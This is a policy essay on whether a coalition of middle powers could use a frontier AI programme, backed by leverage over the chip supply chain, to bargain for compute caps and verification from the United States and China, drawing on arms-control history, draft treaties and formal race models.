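Parts of Leicht's design would make an offer to stop harder to believe. To prevent members from defecting, he would have them irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure. A government that left early would lose its stake in the company. These rules would help persuade Washington that the coalition would finish the project, but they would also give every member's treasury a reason to insist on finishing it. Private investors would also have bought in expecting it to be finished. This is the assurance dilemma again, and a coalition that wanted to bargain would need rules that let members stop together and recover some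 of what they had committed.

The two frontier plans also differ on the value of an unfinished programme. Leicht thinks a project that falls short of the frontier is not worth pursuing for sovereignty, while the Oxford group thinks even a failed attempt would leave its members with better researchers, data and infrastructure. If the Oxford group is right, a coalition that agreed to stop partway would lose less of its investment. It would also keep more of what it had built, which a rival might not like.

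### The distance to the frontier

Compute is the clearest measure of the gap. The Oxford memo uses the research organisation Epoch AI's October 2025 count of known clusters, measured in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. The United States had 1,079,000, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 together had 79,000, less than a thirteenth of the American total. The count leaves out South Korea, Australia and any unreported clusters. Leicht's three million chips would be 38 times the six countries' combined total, and each is considerably more powerful than an H100.

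The number of notable models is a cruder measure, because a model can be notable without being near the frontier. The South Korean science ministry, drawing on Epoch AI's list, counted 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean notable models in 2025. Brookings thinks eight is impressive for the money South Korea spent, but says that Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. Leicht writes that the companies his project would absorb, including Mistral and Canada's Cohere, have not come close to the frontier.

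Middle powers are building AI data centres, but slowly. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion, split about evenly, and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. In February 2025 the Commission had spoken of a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, so Brookings concludes that the public commitment has shrunk. The Oxford memo forecast five gigafactories with over 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the first are now unlikely to operate before about mid-2028.

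Canada has joined EuroHPC, a joint body with a budget of €8.2 billion through which European governments buy supercomputers. According to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, Canada is also spending C$890 million on its first public supercomputer for AI and in early 2027 will choose an organisation to run the project. Its government has promised another C$1.6 billion to Cohere.

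These European and Canadian sums come to about $23 billion, a twentieth of Leicht's budget, even if none of them overlap. That includes all of EuroHPC's budget, some of which pays for quantum computers and other machines that wouldn't help to train a frontier model. Japan's main project, Noetra, has investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, under 1 percent of the number Leicht has in mind. It is aimed at robots and factories, and its first major model is due around 2028. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI.

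These budgets give a rival little reason to expect a middle-power programme to reach the frontier. That could change quickly if several governments approved something like the $500 billion Leicht proposes. Until then, the proposal resembles a missile programme that parliament has not yet been asked to fund.

### American chips and the coercion shield

All of these projects depend on American chips. The Oxford memo recommends that the partnership avoid foreign-owned compute as far as possible, though according to its notes, access to enough computing power in practice means "U.S.-produced GPUs", the type of chip used for AI. Japan's Noetra cluster will also use Nvidia chips. Washington could therefore try to stop a middle-power programme by refusing export licences, with far less expense and risk to itself than sabotage or war.

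Leicht thinks Washington would be tempted to cut off the project's chip supply, since it has already restricted the export of finished models. He hopes Nvidia would at first prevent this, because it likes having many customers and has influence with the Trump administration. Washington might also see no harm in supplying a project it considers hopeless, but American intelligence agencies could change their minds once the project began to succeed.

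He calls his answer the coercion shield. If the US government stopped the chip sales, the coalition would stop supplying things that American AI companies need to get their own chips. The most important are the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The coalition could also withhold raw materials and, if South Korea or Japan joined, memory chips. The threat is aimed at Nvidia as much as at the US government, because Nvidia would lose its own supply and might lobby the government to back down.

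The threat supports a modest request, since Washington would only have to keep letting an American company sell its products. Leicht still calls the plan "a highly risky bet", and several things could weaken it.

South Korea is the strongest source of memory chips, but it is among the countries he thinks are unlikely to join, so the coalition he expects would have to rely mainly on the Netherlands. An embargo on new lithography machines would also take time to have an effect, because chip factories could keep running the machines they already have as long as they had spare parts and servicing. An embargo that worked would eventually cut off the coalition's own supply along with everyone else's, because Nvidia has its most advanced chips made in Taiwan on ASML's machines.

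Washington could respond in other areas where Europe is more vulnerable, such as trade or military cooperation. American rules already cover some chip equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. This gives Washington a way to contest ASML's sales to others, which would also complicate Forethought's idea of threatening to supply China.

Many of the countries involved have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and AI. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August 2026 Reuters reported a draft State Department letter warning that governments could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was undated and may not have been sent. Its immediate target seems to have been a new Chinese organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording would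 also apply to a middle-power programme.

Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their place in the chip supply chain to exert pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It recommends instead that they stockpile chips, buy from several suppliers and make their workloads easy to move between data centres. Those measures would make a programme harder to disrupt without threatening anyone, but they would not supply three million chips.

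### Pressing for a ban without building anything

Other researchers think middle powers should use their economic weight to get limits directly. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers have only a slim chance of competing in a race to superintelligence and little ability to stop the superpowers by acting alone. They could ally with one superpower and hope that it wins and treats them well, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The paper considers this a bad bet, partly because the winner might lose control of its own AI.

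Late in 2025 the same researchers proposed an international agreement to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. Middle powers could start it without American or Chinese support. Members would submit to verification and press everyone else to join. They could use an existing verification design, such as the draft treaty described in *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California.

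Members would first restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider went on to more dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. The agreement would specify in advance which research triggered which penalty, so that outsiders knew what to expect and could not single out one member for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defense.

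The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. The researchers chose this threshold so that no government would have to confront a superpower while the coalition was still small. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow. The researchers hope that one superpower will eventually join to isolate the other, which would then have to follow.

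Leicht's widest coalition (the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea) would not be enough, because it has only about 9 percent of the world's population, though over a quarter of its output. The agreement would also need India or several other very populous countries, most of which have less to offer in the chip supply chain and less reason to quarrel with their main trading partners over AI.

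Washington could also press members one at a time, as in Leicht's plan. One of the proposal's defenders acknowledged that the first version had not dealt with this. He suggested heavy penalties for members who left, but thought penalties would hold a coalition together only if its leaders really feared superintelligence.

The researchers warn that a superpower that believes it is a few years from superintelligence may accept almost any temporary economic loss to get there first. Even total isolation might not stop it then, so they include military measures. For the same reason, the agreement works best early, when few governments are alarmed enough to sign it.

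Other proposals would give lagging states a way to slow the leaders without a rival programme or an embargo. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes AI chips with built-in mechanisms that could enforce agreed rules. Each bloc of countries might then hold a licence that the others needed to run much of their compute, and could threaten to withhold it to negotiate a slowdown. Forethought's writer has a rougher version, in which allies would be able to destroy American data centres if Washington cut off their access to AI. Either arrangement would give middle powers leverage, but the United States would have to agree to it first, and persuading Washington to give other countries that power might be no easier than persuading it to accept limits.

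### Using the same leverage twice

Middle powers could use their control over chip equipment to get access to American models, to protect a programme of their own, or to press for limits. Leicht recognises that the first two conflict, writing that the coercion shield takes some of the coalition's biggest sources of leverage and "spends them on protecting the project". A coalition that wants limits would face the same conflict if it also used that leverage to protect a programme.

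The coalition would still have its machines after a successful threat to withhold them, so in principle it could repeat the threat, but while the project still needed American chips, it would have to reserve that threat for protecting the project. Washington would have kept selling chips in return for an implicit promise that the machines would keep coming. If the coalition later threatened to withhold them unless Washington accepted limits, it would be breaking that promise, and Washington could respond by stopping the chips.

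The best argument for building is that it might turn a weak threat into a strong one. In the worked example, the rival loses 30 if it accepts limits and 50 if the coalition finishes its programme. Suppose the rival would lose only 20 from an embargo, which is too little to make it accept limits. But if it thinks the programme has only a 20 percent chance of success, it expects to lose just 10 by selling the chips, so it would rather sell than face the embargo. The coalition could then build the programme and use it to bargain for limits.

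This works only while the rival underestimates the programme. If the rival thinks the chips would give the programme a 90 percent chance, it knows it will end up accepting limits and losing 30, so it would rather refuse to supply the chips and lose 20 from the embargo. To get the chips, the coalition would need an embargo that made the rival lose more than 30, and such an embargo would have been enough to get the limits without any programme.

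So the programme adds something only if Washington doubts it while the chips are on sale and believes in it afterwards. Leicht's shield relies on the doubt, since he expects the Americans to "tolerate a European project they dismiss", but the second of the four tests requires Washington to believe in the programme. If a coalition announced at the start that it was building AI capability to win limits, it would also be telling Washington what the chips were for.

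The order of events could still favour the coalition. Many American officials would probably dismiss the project at first, and Washington could not take back chips that had already arrived. Once most of the chips were in place, the coalition could also use its control over lithography to press for limits. But it would need to replace the chips as newer ones appeared, and it would have had to hold together for several years, by which time its control over the supply chain might be worth less. According to the trade agreement proposal, the superpowers could probably develop their own supply chains within a handful of years. That may be optimistic for a machine as complicated as ASML's, but an open threat of embargo would give Washington a strong reason to try.

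A coalition that drove the United States to build a separate chip supply chain could lose its leverage and also make any limits it won harder to check. Chips are easier to track when only a few companies can make them. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated so that governments can still restrain AI if they later decide they must.

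## What an offer to stop would have to say

A coalition of middle powers would have to be at least as specific as the Dutch government was in 1984, when it tied its missiles to a count of Soviet SS-20s. With illustrative figures, its offer might read:

1. The United States and China will not train any AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and will raise this cap only with the coalition's consent.
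2. In return, the coalition will halt its frontier programme and use its data centres only to run existing models.
3. All three will register their large chip clusters and admit one another's inspectors.
4. The offer is open for twelve months.
5. Any party may leave on a year's notice, and the coalition may resume building as soon as it receives such notice.
6. If the cap is not in force after twelve months, the coalition will release the money for its next stage without another vote.

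### The limit

The coalition could ask for a cap on training compute, a halt to named kinds of research, or a slower pace. The most detailed model for a cap is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. They want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

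Their draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times the 10²⁴ limit, and 50 to 100 other models had also passed it by then. Companies could keep running those models but could not train them much further.

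Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a stand-in. Compute becomes a worse stand-in each year because, by an estimate they cite, better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to about a third annually. At that rate, after four years under a fixed cap, developers could do with one operation what had taken 81. To hold capabilities steady, the cap would have to fall to about a third of its level each year.

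The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, and faster AI chips. Its designers call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but fear that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous without them. Of the three requests, a research halt is the hardest to check.

An offer to slow down, which sounds the mildest, can be checked if it takes the form of a cap that rises in steps, as Finke (2026) envisages in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Without a cap, no inspector can tell whether a company is moving at half the speed it would otherwise have chosen. A cap is also simple, which Lamberth and Scharre find is a major advantage in arms control.

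Judging by their public statements, Washington and Beijing are not discussing any of these limits. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the talks were to cover testing practices, human judgement, misunderstandings and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. They did not put this in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump said he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

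The coalition could make a more modest request and ask only for warning. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines the two governments declaring large training runs in advance and letting each other monitor them, without any cap. He calls this "a weaker bargain", and doubts that a leader who expected a lasting monopoly would accept even that. The coalition might welcome it as a first step, but would be giving up its programme for too little if it stopped in return.

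The coalition would also need a say over the cap. Under the MIRI draft, a council that begins with only the United States and China could amend the treaty whenever both agreed, while other members could only make recommendations. The coalition might give up its programme, and the two leaders could then raise the cap. The draft leaves room on the council for states with "specific leverage over AI development", and the coalition could ask for a seat and a veto. It would have a good argument, since Scher and colleagues think a deal between the two leaders alone would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

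A cap would leave the leaders with their best existing models and the coalition with weaker ones or none. After the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the coalition's members would probably also want guaranteed access to the leaders' models.

### What the coalition would stop

Data centres are the easiest thing to stop. Operators can switch the chips off while inspectors watch, but they can switch them on again just as easily. The MIRI draft requires chips to be switched off only where inspectors cannot tell what they are doing. Elsewhere the chips could go on running existing models. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables would largely prevent training while still letting the chips run finished models, though engineers could put the fast cables back. Data centres that still earned money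 would make a halt cheaper for the coalition's governments, and so easier to believe.

Chips usually have a useful life of only a few years, so a coalition that halted for five years would return to outdated machines. Its halt would become harder to undo even if it dismantled nothing. Destroying the chips would be more convincing at the start. A country that can buy new chips can recover quickly, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to figures Finke uses. But the coalition would have to buy them from American companies, so scrapping its chips would be a strong promise, and a dangerous one if Washington later broke the agreement.

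The coalition could delete its trained models, but because they are files, it could not prove that nobody had kept a copy. The MIRI draft accepts that old models will remain and limits further training of each to 10²³ operations.

After a stop, the researchers would still know what they had learned, including any methods they had brought from American companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. The coalition could similarly promise to move its staff into AI safety and verification.

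A halt is most complete if it comes before the first large training run, when there is no powerful model to copy and the staff have learned less, but the threat to build is also weakest then.

### What inspectors could see

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which draw a lot of power. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The table extends that estimate to larger clusters, assuming equal efficiency, and adds the researchers' view of how easily outsiders could find clusters of each size.

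| Hidden cluster (H100 equivalents) | Chance of finding it | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Poor | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Good | 3 hours | 12 days |

A cheater with 1,000 hidden chips could finish a run big enough to break MIRI's cap in under two weeks. MIRI's draft would therefore require governments to register every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, within 120 days. Inspectors would work at the registered sites and could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours.

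A cap of 10²⁶ would require much less intrusive inspection, because a cheat would need around 10,000 chips to finish a run that size within a few months. It would still constrain any company with 100,000 chips. But developers could build far more capable systems under it than under the MIRI team's cap, which is low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Inspection would also become more intrusive as the cap was lowered. If it fell threefold a year, it would reach MIRI's level in about four years, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters.

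Inspectors could measure power, heat and network traffic, ask operators to declare what their chips are doing, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it matches. These checks would go further than those under the INF Treaty, whose inspectors watched what left a missile plant's gates. Mechanisms built into the chips could eventually do much of this checking remotely, but in late 2025 the MIRI team thought reliable ones were still two to five years away.

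A few researchers working on a new approach would still be hard to detect, because they might need only ordinary computers. It is also harder to tell what people are using an existing model for than whether they are training a new one. The MIRI team did not think this mattered much in August 2025, because existing models seemed unable to contribute much to building superintelligence, but later models may be able to. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer when it answers, without a new training run.

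Every check also reveals sensitive information about the country being inspected. Daley explains that chip inventories and connections show how quickly a country can mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks are. Records of use can show which sites do national security work and how often a laboratory runs experiments. Details of a training run can expose the laboratory's most valuable industrial process. A government that fears this will restrict what inspectors see, which gives its rival more doubt and more reason to demand access. Daley proposes testing in advance how much each method leaks, and letting the inspected side audit what inspectors collect and keep. He does not claim that these safeguards would work against a hostile state.

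The coalition would probably lose less from inspection than the leaders, because it would have fewer secrets worth stealing. Its bigger problem would be checking on the leaders. Under the MIRI draft, the central technical body would pass all its information to the United States and China, but not to other members. The coalition would need the same data and its own inspectors. It would also need to learn of a violation during the training run, because it would be too late once someone had trained and copied the model.

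### The date

NATO's decision left almost four years before the first missiles arrived. AI might change too much over a similar period for an offer to keep its meaning.

One measure of AI capability is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months.

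By spring 2026 the best model METR had tested could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. If each rate continued from there, the results would be as follows, assuming a 40-hour working week and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Doubling time | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.5 working weeks | 1.4 working years |
| 4 months | 3 working weeks | 33 working years |
| 89 days | 7 working weeks | 700 working years |

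The last column extends trends that could slow, so it is not a forecast. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. Success on test tasks does not guarantee success on real projects. But the estimates differ about fivefold after one year and about 500-fold after four, so a coalition that allowed four years would have little idea what kind of AI it would be limiting by the end. Even the slowest rate leads to systems that complete projects lasting more than a year.

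One year is very short for arms control. START took nine years to negotiate. The MIRI draft allows 120 days to register and gather the chips, which would leave about eight months for talks. That is perhaps enough to agree on a single cap and a list of sites, with the details negotiated afterward.

A one-year deadline would also expire before the coalition had a frontier model, which Leicht expects about two years after launch. The rival would therefore have to judge the threat by the coalition's funding, contracts and construction. A short deadline would at least leave the rival fewer elections to wait out than Moscow had before 1983. The coalition could tie the deadline to a visible step, such as its first large training run, so that letting it pass had an obvious consequence.

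### Expiry and exit

Finke examined how eight earlier agreements, from the Washington naval treaty to the Paris climate agreement, provide for their own end. None defines when its purpose would be achieved and its restrictions could stop. They mostly deal with members that want to leave early.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A party could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and without that danger he would not include a right to withdraw at all. A middle-power coalition might be the most likely outsider to do this, so if it halted, that would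 be a good argument for a longer notice period.

The MIRI draft has no end date and requires a year's notice to withdraw. A country that left would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could sabotage or bomb its facilities if it seemed to be working on superintelligence. The United States and China seem unlikely to hand over their data centres if they withdrew. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of sanctions did not keep North Korea in the NPT, and mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each leader permanently shut down the other's chips.

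With either design, the leaders would be in a better position than the coalition to abandon the limits. They would still have their chips, staff and best models, and could start large training runs as soon as the limits lapsed. A coalition that had dismantled its programme would have to rebuild it first. Finke's fixed term has a similar problem, because two leaders who wanted to race again would only have to let it expire. He also warns that developers who expected the limits to end would use the last months to prepare.

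The coalition's programme gives the leaders a reason to sign, but that reason fades once the programme stops. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025), a member of the MIRI team compares a halt with wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and accepts that such alliances last only as long as the threat. If the leaders stopped fearing superintelligence, the coalition's ability to restart might be all that kept them to the cap. The coalition would therefore want to keep its sites in working order and have the right to resume as soon as anyone gave notice. But the leaders would then think the coalition had only paused.

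### Binding the coalition to both promises

Several governments would have to commit both to building if their offer failed and to stopping if it succeeded. The most promising tool for this is probably the default, meaning what happens if nobody votes.

To back the promise to build, members could pay several years of contributions into a joint fund at the start. When the offer expired, the fund would release the money for the next stage unless the limits were in force. A nervous government would have to win a vote to cancel the programme. If each stage instead needed every member's approval, Washington could end the programme by persuading one member to abstain.

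The promised halt could take effect automatically once inspectors certified that the leaders had registered their clusters and ended training runs above the cap. If it needed unanimous approval, the member with the most data centres or jobs at stake could block it. Someone other than the leaders would also have to take part in the certification.

The offer would have to state the size of the cap in advance. Otherwise the leaders could agree to a cap higher than anything they planned to train, and then demand that the coalition stop. Owners of bargaining chips also often grow attached to them, and a fixed number would make it harder for the coalition to raise its demands if that happened.

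Investors, contractors and staff would need to know beforehand what they would receive if the programme stopped. Paying them for a certified halt would weaken their reasons to oppose one, and publishing the terms would show the rival that the coalition had planned for a halt. The payments would have to depend on the limits being in force, or some members might prefer to abandon the programme for the money.

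Lamberth and Scharre find that whether an arms control agreement is legally binding seems to matter little to its success. Some of their evidence is about conduct in wartime, but it suggests the coalition should worry more about who controls the money than about whether its offer is a treaty. They also find that agreements are easier when fewer countries have to take part, which favours a coalition with a single negotiator, much as the United States negotiated for NATO.

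## Whether the offer would win limits or speed up the race

Here are rough answers to the four tests for each historical case, and for a middle-power AI programme like the one Leicht costed, combined with an offer to stop.

| Programme | Threatens something valued? | Rival expects completion? | Rival believes it would stop? | Cheap to outrun or break? | What the owner got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
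| American battleships, 1921 | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | Limits on the main navies |
| Safeguard, 1972 | Somewhat | Doubtful | Yes | Perhaps, with more warheads | Limits on missile defence |
| Long-range cruise missile, 1970s | Yes | Yes, by about 1975 | No | No, but Moscow could copy it | Kept most versions |
| MX, 1983 | Somewhat | Doubtful | No | Perhaps | Kept the missile |
| NATO's missiles, 1979–87 | Yes | Doubtful until late 1983 | Doubtful until about 1986 | No | A ban on a class of missiles |
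| British and French arsenals, 1980s | Yes | Already built | No offer | No | Exemption from the talks |
| North Korea, 1994 | Yes | Probably | Partly | Only by risking war | Fuel oil, unfinished reactors |
| Iran, 2015 | Yes | Plausible | Yes, with inspectors | Sanctions and sabotage slowed it | Relief from sanctions |
| Middle-power AI programme | Only near the frontier | No, on present budgets | Doubtful | Yes, by export controls or speed | |

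The United States built all the programmes that won limits on a rival's forces. North Korea and Iran did about as well on the tests but got fuel, money and trade instead. This suggests that passing the tests earns a state some concession, and that which one it gets depends on what it asks for and how strong it already is. None of the weaker states in the table seriously asked for limits, so their failure to get any is little evidence that they couldn't have.

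The threat from a new AI model fades faster than the threat from these weapons. A Pershing II that reached West Germany in 1983 was just as dangerous in 1987, but Leicht expects rivals to overtake a new frontier model in about three months. The coalition would in effect be threatening to keep up year after year.

Rivals can also protect themselves against an AI programme in a way that Moscow could not against the Pershing II. Building more Soviet missiles did not reduce the threat from the Pershing II. An AI programme mostly threatens the leaders' lead, at least until its models are good enough to be used as weapons, and the leaders can defend that lead by moving faster.

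The heads of the AI companies worry about losing control of what they build, a fear that admirals in 1921 did not have about their battleships. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This worry helps the coalition, because a government that shared it would give up less by accepting limits than Britain or the Soviet Union did, so a weaker threat might be enough.

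### How a third developer could win limits

In a television interview broadcast on 8 November, President Donald Trump said that whoever wins the AI race wins, and that only the United States and China are in it, according to Lautier in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. If he believes this, he has a strong reason to refuse limits, because they would mean giving up a chance to lead alone. A third developer that both countries expected to keep up would remove that chance. This applies Cooper's argument about arms racing to a prize that both countries are chasing.

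A third developer might also make both leading countries want limits that bind everyone. Scher and colleagues think a deal between Washington and Beijing would last only until the next developer caught up. The two governments can put the problem off while that developer is years behind, but once it is close, neither can make itself safe by dealing only with the other.

The coalition would also have a programme of its own that it could offer to stop. Lamberth and Scharre found that states usually hold back because they fear a response in kind, which a government with no programme can't make. Forethought's writer opposes a middle-power frontier programme but lists several benefits of stronger middle powers. They could press Washington and Beijing to slow down, and when several parties bargain they tend to appeal to shared norms, which can improve the agreement. The writer calls the list a brainstorm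 and admits that living in Britain makes him biased.

Anthropic's experience provides some evidence from the AI industry that building a frontier system gives a company influence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that a careful company at the frontier can pull the others towards safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top". In September he promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI promised the same, and a White House accord with the leading companies that month recommended similar steps. OpenAI seems unlikely to have made that promise in response to a company with no frontier model.

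But Anthropic won a safety practice rather than a limit on anyone, and the practice has already weakened. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi says the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### How it could speed everyone up

Anthropic's history also supports the opposite view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and says the company has tried for six years to manage this tension. Zvi argues, more harshly, that by racing to superintelligence in order to improve the race, Anthropic induces others to do both. A coalition of governments would be making a similar bet that joining the race could eventually slow it.

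The coalition would start well behind and depend on chips that Washington could withhold, but it could catch up partly by copying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months, judging by release dates. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute, which alone should give them a lead of around 13 months. So China seems to recover about half of the gap by following the American laboratories. The methods include training on the answers of American models (known as distillation), buying training data months later at a much lower price, reading published research and stealing secrets.

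The coalition could use the legal methods too, but the American companies are making them harder to use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects people to find ways around them. A laboratory also can't threaten to overtake the one it copies from, so the coalition would need new methods of its own, or better security than most new organisations manage. Otherwise everyone else could learn from its laboratory too. Its staff would have come from American companies, and some would later leave for other employers.

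ChinaTalk also argues that the United States could slow down without an agreement with China. Suppose copying American models saves Chinese laboratories six months. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap between the two countries might hardly change.

Washington can slow down on its own only if its nearest competitor is behind and short of chips. A coalition with three million chips and American-trained researchers would be neither behind nor short of chips. If it succeeded, it would take away the option Washington now has, in order to force a slowdown that Washington might have chosen anyway. That seems to me a more serious objection than the cost.

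In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Some companies have slowed down a little anyway. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Each new competitor puts a company that pauses at a greater disadvantage.

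One reply is that the race is already so fast that another competitor would hardly matter. Leicht's project would spend about $125 billion a year, while five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. This reply is fairly convincing for the companies, which already have several competitors, but less so for governments. If Trump counts only China as a rival, the coalition would be a second one.

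### When the rival can buy speed

In the worked example, the rival could carry on, accept limits or obstruct the programme. If the coalition has protected itself against obstruction by spreading its sites and stockpiling chips, the rival can still spend 15 on moving faster. That would reduce the harm from a finished programme from 50 to 10, because the coalition's models would be out of date when they arrived.

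| Rival's course | Completion 30% likely | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 85 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Accept limits | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Spend 15 on speed | 82 | 80 | 77 | 75 |

If the rival thinks the coalition is 80 percent likely to finish, carrying on as before is worth 60 to it, so it would accept limits, as the coalition planned, if it could not speed up. But speeding up leaves it with 100 − 15 − 8 = 77, so it races. Speeding up beats accepting limits even if the rival is certain that the coalition will finish. Below 37.5 percent, the rival carries on as before. So in this example, making the threat more believable moves the rival from ignoring the coalition to racing it, but never to an agreement.

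With slightly different numbers, the rival would accept limits. At 80 percent, it prefers limits if speeding up costs it more than 22, or if the finished programme would still do it more than about 19 of harm after it had sped up. It would also accept limits if its leaders thought that moving faster would raise the risk of losing control of their own AI, and counted that as a loss of more than 7. A coalition might therefore gain more from evidence that rushing is dangerous than from another data centre.

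### Two leaders who must both say yes

This example has only one rival, but a cap on frontier AI needs both Washington and Beijing. Suppose limits are worth 70 to each if the other complies and 40 if the other cheats, while carrying on is worth 60 because neither can outrun the coalition. Each would then refuse the offer if it saw more than a one in three chance that the other would cheat, even though it could not outrun the coalition.

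An agreement that takes effect only when both sides have ratified it would remove the danger of signing alone, but not the danger of cheating. Dealing with cheating would require inspection, which the coalition could not provide by building AI capability.

The two leaders would also see the programme differently, because most of its likely members are American allies. Washington might regard an allied frontier laboratory as insurance against China and not mind it much. Beijing might regard it as a second American programme and speed up in response. In the INF talks, Moscow wanted British and French missiles counted on the American side, and Beijing could make the same demand about the coalition's chips. The coalition would need to threaten both leaders enough to make them want limits, without leading either to think it was on the other's side.

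### What models of AI races find

Formal models mostly deal with the narrower question of how careful developers are when they have no agreement. The best-known one is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of caution, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus caution wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Enmity, *e*, is how much the teams mind losing to each other.

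If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, each settles on a caution of *μ*/(*ne*), capped at 1 (full caution). Below that cap, going from two teams to three cuts caution by a third. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* and *e* are both 1, meaning that skill varies as much as caution can and each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
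|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 50% | 67% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 75% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 75% |

A third team makes things worse in every row, but it slightly lowers the danger when the teams hardly care who wins (*e* is below one-seventh) and each knows only its own skill. The winner is then likely to be more skilled and can take more care. Washington and Beijing seem to care more than that about who wins.

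The last row is the most relevant to the middle-power question. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team's caution equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a third-placed team has no effect. If the coalition stayed behind both the United States and China, it would add no danger in this model, but it would also give neither of them anything to fear. It would matter only after it overtook one of them, and any further gain on the leader would then make the leader less careful.

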